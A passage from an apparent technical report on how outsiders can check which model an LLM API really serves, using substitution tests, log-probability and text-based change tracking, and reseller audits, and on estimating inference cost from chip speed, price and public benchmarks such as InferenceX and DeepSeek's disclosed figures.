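A failed test doesn't show why the replies differ. Replies from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the reference replies about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. But Perplexity's replies looked like less varied versions of the reference replies, and a different randomness setting could also cause that.

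Passing is also limited evidence. Only two companies disclosed changes of this kind, and one of them, Together AI, disclosed quantisation but passed every test. Either its endpoints in the study ran at full precision or the test missed the difference. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.

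### Small substitutions and numerical noise

A provider that wants to avoid detection can make the test much harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined several ways to do this, including sending only some requests to a cheaper model. The distance in Gao and colleagues' test then shrinks with the square of the share:

*distance for a mixture = share² × distance for a full substitution*

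If the cheaper model answers 20% of requests, the distance is only 4% of what it would be if that model answered all of them, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many replies to detect the substitution. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with large Llama models, when 20% of replies came from the 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

For smaller models, one study found that the test's power was below 20% even when the quantised copy answered every request, far below the median that Gao and colleagues reported. The two studies set the threshold differently, which may explain part of the gap. An auditor should measure the power for the model being tested instead of relying on a published average.

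Other tests on text did no better against quantisation:

- Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the outputs of a quantised model from those of the original. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of classifier can distinguish unrelated models about 98% of the time.
- They asked models to identify themselves. The models often knew their family name, but gave correct answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. An instruction from the provider to claim another identity usually worked as well.
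- They compared benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

The studies used different models and tasks, which may explain why the last result seems to conflict with the 9-point loss in *Token Arena*. Small numerical errors have much more room to accumulate in a long chain of reasoning than in a short multiple-choice answer.

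Some APIs return log probabilities along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. They are much more sensitive than the text to a change in the weights, because two models can produce the same word but assign it slightly different probabilities. A large difference between the API's log probabilities and those from a trusted copy of the model suggests a substitution.

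But log probabilities also differ between unaltered copies of the same model. Chips and software packages round and order their arithmetic differently, and the result can depend on which other customers' requests are in the same batch. Cai and colleagues saw log probabilities shift when they ran the same model on H100 and A100 chips or with different software. A threshold strict enough to catch an 8-bit copy could therefore also flag a provider that runs the original model on different hardware. Even with randomness turned off, the text from commercial APIs never exactly matched the output of the researchers' own copy on 100 prompts.

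Cai and colleagues first called log probabilities the strongest software technique, though not accurate enough. But in the abstract of the later conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, they say that numerical variation in production defeats methods based on log probabilities. They recommend secure hardware, which they also tested. Many providers don't return log probabilities at all. In March 2025, OpenAI offered them for up to 20 tokens at each position and Anthropic offered none.

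### A test that looks like ordinary traffic

Gao and colleagues' test sends the same prompt about ten times, which a dishonest provider might notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary user questions:

1. The tester gets one reply from the API and 100 from a trusted copy of the model.
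2. The trusted copy scores every reply. At each position, it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely and finds the rank of the token in the reply. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a reply full of surprising words gets a high score.
3. The tester finds the API reply's percentile among the 100 reference scores.
4. After 100 prompts, the tester checks whether the percentiles are evenly spread.

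If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others, so about ten of the 100 percentiles should be in each tenth of the range. If the API serves a quantised copy that produces slightly more surprising words, too many percentiles will be near the top.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on quantised models, with the same number of API requests. The figures below are each test's power, averaged over every possible share of substituted replies from none to all:

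| Substitute | Rank test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test is better at detecting 4-bit copies, but neither test reliably detects 8-bit copies. This is a serious gap for a benchmark rerun because 8-bit serving is the kind that *Token Arena* linked to lower mathematics scores.

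In a trial on live services, the distance test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral every time, while the rank test rarely did. Zhu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a missing space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the distance test's detection rate fell to 21%. A tester who published the first result would have accused Hugging Face of changing the model when the cause was a formatting error.

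### Vendors of Kimi K2

Developers of open-weight models also have a reason to test other companies' copies, because a badly configured copy can damage the model's reputation. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, wrote in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that the model's performance varied between vendors and that customers could not easily check it.

Moonshot AI's test examines tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to run a search or a program. According to its documentation, EvalScope's adaptation of the test, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of conversations to the vendor and compares when and how the model calls tools against the record from Moonshot's own API. In November 2025 results on Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* page, the official API made 1,958 tool calls and the vendor Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer. All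 of Fireworks' calls had the correct format, so a test of format alone would have missed the difference.

Moonshot later extended the checks to images, mathematics and coding. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it explains that it included the 2025 AIME because long answers expose faults in memory handling and quantisation that short benchmarks hide. The official API scored 98.4%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. With 30 problems, that is 960 answers, and the standard error is at most:

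*√(0.984 × 0.016 / 960) ≈ 0.4 percentage points*

A vendor that scored two points lower under the same settings would therefore probably have a real fault. This precision takes a lot of compute, though. Moonshot estimates that the whole set of checks takes about 15 hours on 16 Nvidia H20 chips.

Most of the faults Moonshot describes are configuration mistakes, and wrong settings for randomness caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, advises K2 users to get a version with updated chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation in the format the model expects. An outdated template can cause errors even when the weights are correct. Moonshot competes with the vendors it tests, but others can check its results using the open weights and published test software.

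### Tracking one API over time

A tester who has no trusted copy of a model can still check whether an API has changed by comparing its current outputs with earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" every hour, ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. They average them over many requests to reduce noise, then test whether the averages have shifted. Checking an endpoint hourly for a year this way would cost $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. In laboratory tests, the method could detect one additional training step.

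One study monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at that rate everywhere, about a third of endpoints would change within six months of a benchmark run. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models, and none were in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Of four providers asked about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

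The log-probability method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs only text. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, a model normally returns its most likely token every time, but when two tokens are nearly tied, tiny numerical variations decide between them, so both appear across repeated requests. Even a slight change in the weights can break the tie, after which only one of them appears.

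To find such prompts, the tester sends many short random inputs three times each and keeps those whose replies differ. The tester records 50 replies to each of five of these prompts, then sends each prompt three times a day. If the ties are exact and the model hasn't changed, the three replies to one prompt will all match a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

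Eight of the 53 endpoints tested in a 23-day trial showed a lasting change. Together AI's public change log confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A benchmark run under the old name after that date would have measured the new model.

Reasoning models are harder to track this way because they write their reasoning before the answer. The method can use the first word of the reasoning if the provider shows it, but it failed on two Amazon endpoints that hide the reasoning. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning, so the cheapest text-only method is a poor fit for the models behind most of the disputed cost claims.

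### Faults that Anthropic's own tests missed

Even the provider may not know that its model has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that had made Claude's answers worse since early August:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
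- A configuration error on some of Google's TPU chips sometimes made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code.
- A change to the code that selects tokens exposed a fault in the chips' compiler, which could remove the likeliest token from consideration.

Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and it began investigating only after user complaints increased.

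An outside test would probably have missed the routing error too. A 16% share of misrouted requests reduces the distance to less than 3% of its full value, by the formula for mixtures. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so one tester could have got degraded answers throughout a long task while another saw nothing wrong. The chance of detection also depended on the platform, since misrouting on Amazon's service never exceeded 0.18% of requests.

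Anthropic also wrote that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders could look for daily patterns in an API's answers, but a pattern alone would not show whether the company had caused it deliberately.

### Closed models

For an open-weight model, testers can use the published weights as a reference that the provider can't alter. For a closed model, outsiders have to use an API as the reference. This works well enough for checking resellers, because testers can compare a reseller's replies with those from the developer's own API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds fingerprints of models, including Claude and GPT models, from such reference APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its replies matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

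A reseller can also deliver the right model at the wrong reasoning effort. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests for this without a reference during the audit. The tester sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort the customer pays for and once at a lower one, and scores both answers. If the reseller secretly treats the two requests alike, each is equally likely to get the better answer, so if the higher-effort request keeps getting it, the reseller must be treating them differently.

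The evidence accumulates in a running score like the one in Velasco and colleagues' test for inflated token counts, and the threshold is again 20. Here a high score counts in the reseller's favour. After *n* wins in a row, the score is:

*(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (n + 1)*

The formula gives 18.1 for six wins and 31.9 for seven, so a reseller can pass after seven pairs of requests. Zhang and colleagues tested seven resellers, and six failed for at least one model. Nine of the 89 audits pointed to less reasoning than the customer had paid for. Another 11 pointed to more than the customer had asked for, which raises the bill when the reseller charges by the token.

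Passing the test shows only that the higher setting did better than the lower one. A reseller that secretly ran "high" when customers requested "max" could still beat "low" every time. The method also fails for GPT-6 Astra, which solved the puzzles as well at low effort as at high effort. An audit of Claude Fable 5.2 would cost more than $10.

The developer's own API cannot be checked by such a comparison, because no more authoritative copy exists. It can only be checked for drift, which *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes from substitution. In drift, the name stays the same and the provider considers the model unchanged, but the configuration may differ from the one somebody evaluated a month earlier.

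Small samples can make drift look more certain than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash at low effort scored between 71% and 87% on the same type of puzzle on four dates, and concluded that the model's behaviour varies over time. Their audits of this model used 28 to 38 pairs of requests. If these scores come from samples of that size, each has a standard error of about 7 points, and chance alone could produce the whole difference.

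Monitoring also has to start before the change. If a lab runs a benchmark on an internal version of a model and then sells a slightly different one, even a customer's first recorded reply comes from the second version. Records from an independent test at launch can help, such as the answers and costs that ARC Prize publishes for its public tasks. A later tester could run each task many times and check where the original cost falls among the new ones, much as in the rank test. If the original costs were consistently near the bottom, the tester would know that the model or its run conditions had changed since ARC Prize's run, but not which. The tester also wouldn't know whether ARC Prize had tested the model the lab used for its announcement.

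## Estimating cost from speed, price and hardware

To estimate what a provider spent on a token count they trust, outsiders have to work out how many tokens a chip can generate per second and what an hour of the chip costs. Other people can test the estimate by running the model if it is open-weight, but outsiders lack the most important inputs for a closed model.

### Two limits on speed

Erdil breaks the generation of text into steps. In each step, the model produces one new token for every user in the batch. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do the arithmetic for each user. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

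*time per step = the larger of*
*(bytes per parameter × parameters / memory bandwidth) and*
*(2 × parameters × users / operations per second)*

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second. The chip reads the parameters once for all the users together, so the read takes as long for one user as for a hundred, but each user adds arithmetic.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each on a single H100. By Erdil's figures, this chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes per second and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Reading the parameters takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user takes 0.07. At $2 an hour, the batch size has this effect:

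| Users in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 47 | $11.78 |
| 10 | 21 ms | 47 | $1.18 |
| 100 | 21 ms | 47 | $0.12 |
| 303 | 21 ms | 47 | $0.04 |
| 1,000 | 70 ms | 14 | $0.04 |

Up to 303 users, each extra user adds almost nothing to the provider's cost. Beyond that, adding users makes everyone wait longer and saves the provider nothing. Erdil calls this threshold the critical batch size. In this simple version of the calculation, it depends only on the chip and the number format, so it is the same for small and large language models.

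For each new token, the chip also has to read a stored record of the user's earlier text, and it has to do this separately for each user. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that with a context of 100,000 tokens, the chip reads 36 gigabytes for each new token. On H100s at $2 an hour, this alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, however large the batch. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token of context. The last tokens of a long chain of reasoning can therefore cost much more than the first ones, and the difference depends on design choices that closed labs don't publish.

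Mixture-of-experts models are the other complication. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, but different tokens need different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that a large batch may therefore require reading nearly the whole model. This design reduces arithmetic, but the model needs many more simultaneous users before it becomes cheap to run.

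### Speed for one user and cost per token

A provider can give each user faster answers by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip reads a smaller part. But the chips then have to exchange results several times per layer, which takes time. Erdil finds that for short texts this delay limits speed more than memory bandwidth does. Past a certain number of chips, adding more makes the answers slower.

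Faster service also costs more, because the provider has to use smaller batches or more chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives measurements from InferenceX, the firm's public benchmark of AI hardware. The H200 is a successor to the H100 and has more memory.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,388 | $0.24 |
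| 50 | 982 | $0.34 |
| 75 | 647 | $0.52 |
| 100 | 249 | $1.36 |

Serving each user about three times as fast costs nearly six times as much per token. This may partly explain why OpenAI charges double for GPT-6 Astra's fast mode, though the price could also reflect what customers will pay.

The dollar figures assume $1.22 per chip-hour, SemiAnalysis' estimate for a very large cloud company. At the retail rate of $2.05, the cost at 50 tokens per second rises from $0.34 to $0.58 per million tokens. These figures count input and output tokens together, and each request has 8,000 input tokens. If the answer has 1,000 tokens, $0.34 per million total tokens equals $3.06 per million output tokens. Comparing the $0.34 with a list price for output would therefore overstate the provider's margin.

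Providers can partly avoid the trade-off between speed and cost with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single step. The method doesn't change the quality of the text, because the rule for rejecting drafted tokens preserves the large model's own probabilities. Erdil estimates that it can double the speed at the same cost per token.

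### An estimate for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as V3, and its parameters are public. The estimate below assumes 72 H100s at $2 an hour, 256 users per chip and 2,000 tokens of context per user.

1. The parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Spread over 72 chips, that is 9.3 gigabytes per chip. With so many users, nearly every expert is in use, so each chip reads all of its share in every step.
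2. Each token of context takes up about 60 kilobytes, by Erdil's figure. For 256 users with 2,000 tokens each, that is another 30.7 gigabytes.
3. Reading these 40 gigabytes at 3.3 trillion bytes per second takes 12.1 milliseconds.
4. The arithmetic is 2 × 37 billion × 256, or 1.9 × 10¹³ operations, which takes 9.5 milliseconds.
5. Reading takes longer, so a step lasts 12.1 milliseconds. Each chip produces 256 tokens in that time, or 21,100 per second.
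6. At $2 an hour, a million output tokens cost 2.6 cents.

These assumptions match an experiment by LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,282 output tokens per second for a machine with eight H100s, or 2,785 per chip. At $2 per chip per hour, that is 20 cents per million tokens. The estimate is therefore 7.6 times too low.

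Most of the error comes from assuming that the chips run at their advertised speeds and from leaving out the exchange of data between chips, the uneven load on different experts and the arithmetic for attention, which is unusually heavy in DeepSeek's design.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found an error of similar size. Epoch built a more detailed model of this kind, which overestimated the chips' output fivefold on average when compared with real runs from InferenceX. Epoch corrected this by fitting the model to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, another large open-weight language model. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and each step took an extra 5 milliseconds.

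With these corrections, the estimate for R1 becomes 45 milliseconds per step and 9.9 cents per million tokens. The estimated cost is still only half the measured cost, although the corrections came from a different model, mostly on other hardware settings. An outsider probably can't get much closer than a factor of two without running the model.

### DeepSeek's figures for its own service

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints the operating figures behind DeepSeek's reported cost of $87,072 a day. The figures cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. V3 and R1 together took in 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. A machine processed about 73,700 tokens per second when reading input, including cached tokens, and about 14,800 when generating output.

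Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* adds the number of machines. The service occupied 226.75 on average and 278 at its peak, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. These numbers allow three checks:

- *Cost.* 226.75 machines × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 is $87,072, exactly the published figure.
- *Revenue.* At R1's prices of $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output, the day's tokens come to about $562,100. DeepSeek reported $562,027.
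- *Machines.* Generating 168 billion tokens in a day at 14,800 per second takes 131 machines. Reading 608 billion at 73,700 per second takes 95. The total is within one machine of the reported average.

DeepSeek's figures compare well with ARC Prize's table for the o3 preview, which failed simple checks of this kind. But the third check may be weak, because the speeds were bound to match if DeepSeek calculated them by dividing its tokens by its machine-hours.

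Throughput is the part outsiders could test. In May 2025, the SGLang team ran DeepSeek-V3 on 12 machines with eight H100s each, provided by the hosting company Atlas Cloud, using several software components that DeepSeek had published. Like DeepSeek, the team read prompts and generated text on separate machines, because reading is limited mainly by arithmetic and generation by memory. It measured each stage on the assumption that the other was never a bottleneck.

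| Tokens per second per machine | Reading input | Generating output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's live service | 32,206 | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek's own test profile | 62,713 | 18,598 |
| SGLang | 50,302 | 22,282 |
| SGLang, partly simulated | 59,337 | 17,373 |

The input column leaves out cached tokens, which is why the live service shows 32,206 instead of 73,700.

SGLang's 22,282 can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's 14,800, because SGLang used 2,000-token prompts, while DeepSeek's users had an average context of 4,989 tokens. For a fairer comparison, the SGLang team used 4,000-token contexts and simulated DeepSeek's form of speculative decoding by artificially slowing the attention step and assuming that the model would accept 70% of the drafted tokens. This gave 17,373. For input, the team simulated a perfectly even load across the experts and got 59,337.

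The experiment makes DeepSeek's throughput credible, because outsiders with nearly the same chips got more tokens per machine than DeepSeek reported for its live service. vLLM's developers later came close with different software, reaching 2,200 tokens per second per H200, or 17,600 for eight chips.

The SGLang team's system served each user more slowly than DeepSeek's, however. It took about 100 milliseconds per token, so a user would wait two to five seconds for the first token and then receive about 10 per second, while DeepSeek reported 20 to 22. Slower service is cheaper to provide, so the team had an easier task in this respect. In the partly simulated run, 1,024 users per machine shared 17,373 tokens per second, or about 17 each, which is much closer to DeepSeek's speed.

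LMSYS also announced that its setup reduced the cost to $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's list price for its chat model. That figure equals $16 an hour for eight chips divided by 22,282 tokens per second, so it covers only the machines that generate text. DeepSeek's service processed 1.6 uncached input tokens for every output token. Including that input, at SGLang's processing speed of 52,300 tokens per second for shorter prompts, would raise the cost to about $0.33 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's own total of $87,072 is equivalent to $0.52 per million output tokens. A live service should cost more than a test because its load varies during the day, while a test can keep every machine fully loaded.

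Only DeepSeek's records could confirm the number of machines and tokens, but an outsider can test how much the assumed rent of $2 matters. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53 in October 2026. At that higher rate, DeepSeek's day would have cost about $153,700, and its theoretical revenue would still have been 3.7 times the cost. The conclusion that R1's list price was well above the hardware cost therefore doesn't depend on the exact rent.

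The data doesn't verify that DeepSeek's approach is commercially feasible, although Pandaily writes that it does. The theoretical revenue counts tokens from DeepSeek's website and app at R1's API price, and the cost leaves out staff and training.

### The same estimate for a closed model

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.5 or the hardware it runs on. Outsiders have two clues to its size, which are its speed and its price. Epoch AI measured 30 to 35 tokens per second in spot checks in May 2026, and OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens.

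Erdil's rule of thumb for getting from speed to size is that the speed of a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) falls with the square root of its parameter count. In 2024, the fastest service on Nvidia chips ran a model with 8 billion parameters at about 400 tokens per second. The rule then gives:

*parameters ≈ 8 billion × (400 / speed)²*

The rule implies that GPT-5.5, at 33 tokens per second, has 1.2 trillion parameters. That estimate is unreliable, because the rule gives inconsistent results for models of known size. DeepSeek's 21 tokens per second would imply 2.9 trillion parameters, more than four times R1's total and 78 times the number it uses per token. Kimi K2.6 ran at about 35 tokens per second, which implies 1 trillion parameters. This happens to match its total, but it uses only 32 billion per token.

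The rule fails because it describes the fastest speed the hardware allows, and a provider can choose to run a model more slowly to save money. A measured speed gives at most an upper limit on the model's size, and only when the type of chip and model is known. Speed is more useful for ruling out particular setups. The o3 preview's published running times implied 716 tokens per second if each sample was a single stream, but the highest speed Erdil calculates for five large models on H100s is 215 tokens per second. OpenAI therefore probably split each sample into parallel streams, or used a much smaller model or very different hardware.

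Estimating from price gives a different range. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of what it charges for GPT models, while Moonshot AI sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost, at $4 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5 would then cost OpenAI $15 per million, 3.75 times as much as Kimi. If cost is proportional to active parameters, GPT-5.5 has about 120 billion active parameters. That estimate falls to 37 billion if OpenAI's margin is as large as the theoretical one in DeepSeek's disclosure, and rises to 216 billion if the margin is only 10%. Epoch AI concludes only that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5.

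An outsider can't use such a size to calculate the provider's cost, because the guess about the margin already contains the answer. But 37 to 216 billion is a reasonable range to try. The other unknowns then widen the estimate further:

| Unknown | Range | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion to 216 billion | 5.8-fold |
| Type of chip | GB200 or H100 | 7.2-fold |
| Price of a chip-hour | Large owner's cost or retail rent | 1.7-fold |
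| All three together | | about 70-fold |

The cost of running a model depends on the chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, running R1 at 54 tokens per second per user cost $0.59 per million tokens on H100s and $0.082 on GB200s, a newer Nvidia system. The estimate of how rental prices affect cost uses SemiAnalysis' rates for the H200.

The range runs from $0.082 to about $5.80 per million tokens. In the earlier worked example, where the customer paid 51 cents, a 70-fold range could put the provider's cost anywhere from 1 cent to 70 cents, so the estimate couldn't establish whether the provider made a profit.

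An outsider who knew the chip could remove the largest factor in the table, though providers often use several kinds of chip at once. Raw output per chip varies even more. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens per second for R1 on a machine with H20s, a weaker chip that Ant Group uses in large numbers. If the machine has eight chips, each produces about 710 tokens per second. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), a GB200 chip produced 13,386, though with shorter prompts and some of the parameters stored in 4 bits.

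### Four rented H200s

Some companies have tested cost claims by renting hardware and running the model themselves. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) describes a firm that paid $13,200 a month to rent four chips, twice its bill for Claude. The setup was also no cheaper than DeepSeek's list price.

Going by list prices alone, one model can appear to cost about 80 times as much as another. *Replacing Claude with DeepSeek V4 in Claude Code*, a developer's blog post, lists the price of 100 million tokens as $848 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $10.52 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The comparison assumes that both models would use the same number of tokens for the same work, which is often false.

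The firm's result doesn't contradict a claim of this kind, because DeepSeek's list price is for customers who share its machines with many others. The firm had machines to itself and paid for them even when they were idle.

The cost per token depends heavily on how busy the chips are. In a 30-day month, $13,200 for four chips is $4.58 per chip-hour, more than twice the retail rate SemiAnalysis uses for the H200. Suppose each chip could process 1,000 tokens per second under full load, about what SemiAnalysis measured for R1 at 50 tokens per second per user. Running at full load day and night, the four chips would process 10.4 billion tokens a month, at $1.27 per million tokens. If the firm kept them busy a quarter of the time, roughly office hours, the cost would be $5.09 per million, and at 5% it would be $25.

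DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens in the developer's comparison. To match that price, the four chips would have to run 4.5 times as fast as assumed, at full load around the clock. A smaller model than R1 might reach that speed, but a single firm is unlikely to have enough work to keep the chips fully loaded overnight.

Light use raises the cost per token even when the hardware isn't idle, because batches are smaller and the cost of reading the parameters is split among fewer tokens. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) measured this on H100s and A100s and found that the cost per token rises most steeply at very low load. It cites an earlier experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. A test with one or two users can therefore greatly overstate a model's cost, even if the tester measures everything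 correctly.

In 2026, the research institute imec compared its own hardware with commercial APIs for coding agents. It warns that saving money is probably not a good reason to switch to your own hardware, and considers privacy a better one.

### Public hardware benchmarks

Outsiders who can't afford a rack of chips can use published measurements, such as those from InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), which covers open-weight models on Nvidia and AMD chips. It records throughput at different speeds per user for each combination of model, chip and software. SemiAnalysis publishes the code and settings, so others can repeat a run on the same hardware.

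InferenceX also converts throughput into a cost per token. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, this is what a very large cloud company would spend to own and run the chips, divided by the total number of input and output tokens. One set of tests uses requests of fixed length, and another, called AgentX, replays real coding-agent sessions, in which the context grows with every turn and most of the input comes from the cache. AgentX is a better guide to the cost of an agentic benchmark, while the fixed-length tests make it easier to compare chips.

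Which chip is cheapest depends on conditions such as the model and the serving speed. The GB200 was 86% cheaper than the H100 for R1 at 54 tokens per second per user. But for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists the GB200 at $5.92 per million tokens and the B300, another recent Nvidia chip, at $1.41. An outsider who knows that a lab uses GB200s still needs to know how fast the lab serves its users to estimate its costs.

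SemiAnalysis publishes the benchmark results, but the companies whose products it compares help tune those products for the tests. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) describes joint work with Nvidia on faster software for the benchmark. SemiAnalysis also lists OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft among the project's supporters. The results therefore describe expert setups, which an ordinary company may not match. This isn't necessarily a defect, because large providers also tune their systems, and a badly configured run would be a poor measure of what a chip can do.

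Tuning can matter more than the choice of chip. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers improved the performance of DeepSeek V4 more than 100-fold in the first 26 days after its release. A cost estimate based on the first day's results would soon have been too high by a factor of 100, even though the model and chips were the same.

MLPerf Inference is a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Chip makers, server makers and cloud providers test their own systems and submit the results, which other participants review before publication. The benchmark fixes the model and the minimum accuracy, and measures how many requests or tokens a system can process per second. Some tests also limit how long a user may wait. MLPerf doesn't convert the results into a cost per token, so an outsider needs a price for the hardware to estimate one.

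Neither benchmark includes models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because the testers need access to a model's weights. For those models, the benchmarks can only help with the hardware part of the estimate.

### How accurate outside estimates are

Outsiders have had some success estimating costs for open-weight models. Erdil compared an early version of the theory with 2024 data on commercial services for two Llama 3 models. The fastest provider ran within a factor of two of the calculated maximum speed, and its price was less than twice the rental cost of the chips. Competition probably helped, since any company could serve these models and none could charge much more than the others.

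The fuller version of Erdil's calculation initially ruled out a combination of speed and price that the leading provider of Llama 3 70B was actually offering, even assuming 8-bit parameters. Adding speculative decoding to the calculation removed the conflict. This explanation is reasonable, but Erdil arrived at it only because the model's size was public. If the model had been closed, an outsider would probably have concluded that it was smaller than it was.

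Erdil writes that the theory predicts many facts without any adjustment to fit the data, which is true of the limits on speed. But to predict which speed providers would choose, Erdil needed a number for how much customers value faster answers, and picked one that agreed with the market data.

Even a developer's own tests can be a poor guide to its operating costs. DeepSeek's test profile processed input almost twice as fast as its live service did. An outsider who knew DeepSeek's model, chips and software perfectly could still have misjudged the live speed, because the difference depends on traffic.

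Estimates for closed models can hardly be checked, because the labs don't publish their serving costs. The closest available check is a statement about training compute by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. According to Kaplan, Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

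Kaplan has access to the real figures, but outsiders can't check the statement against Anthropic's records, and a company may want its models to look efficient. If Kaplan is right, training estimates are too high, whereas the calculation for R1 made the model look 7.6 times cheaper to run than it was. An outsider therefore can't correct an estimate for a closed model by assuming that such estimates always err in the same direction.

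## Attested hardware, proofs and re-execution

A lab could prove some facts about a run without publishing its weights or serving records. It could run the model on hardware that signs a statement about the program, let a trusted party repeat the computation, or attach a mathematical proof to the answer. These methods can identify the model behind an answer and, in some cases, confirm how many tokens it generated, but they can't show what a benchmark result cost in total.

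### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment isolates a program from everything else on a machine, including the machine's owner. Nvidia supports this on the H100 and on its newer Blackwell chips. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which program it is running. A distant user can check it as follows:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
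2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, and the software computes a hash of the model's weights. Changing a single parameter would change the second hash completely.
3. The user sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, the random number and an encryption key that belongs to the isolated program.
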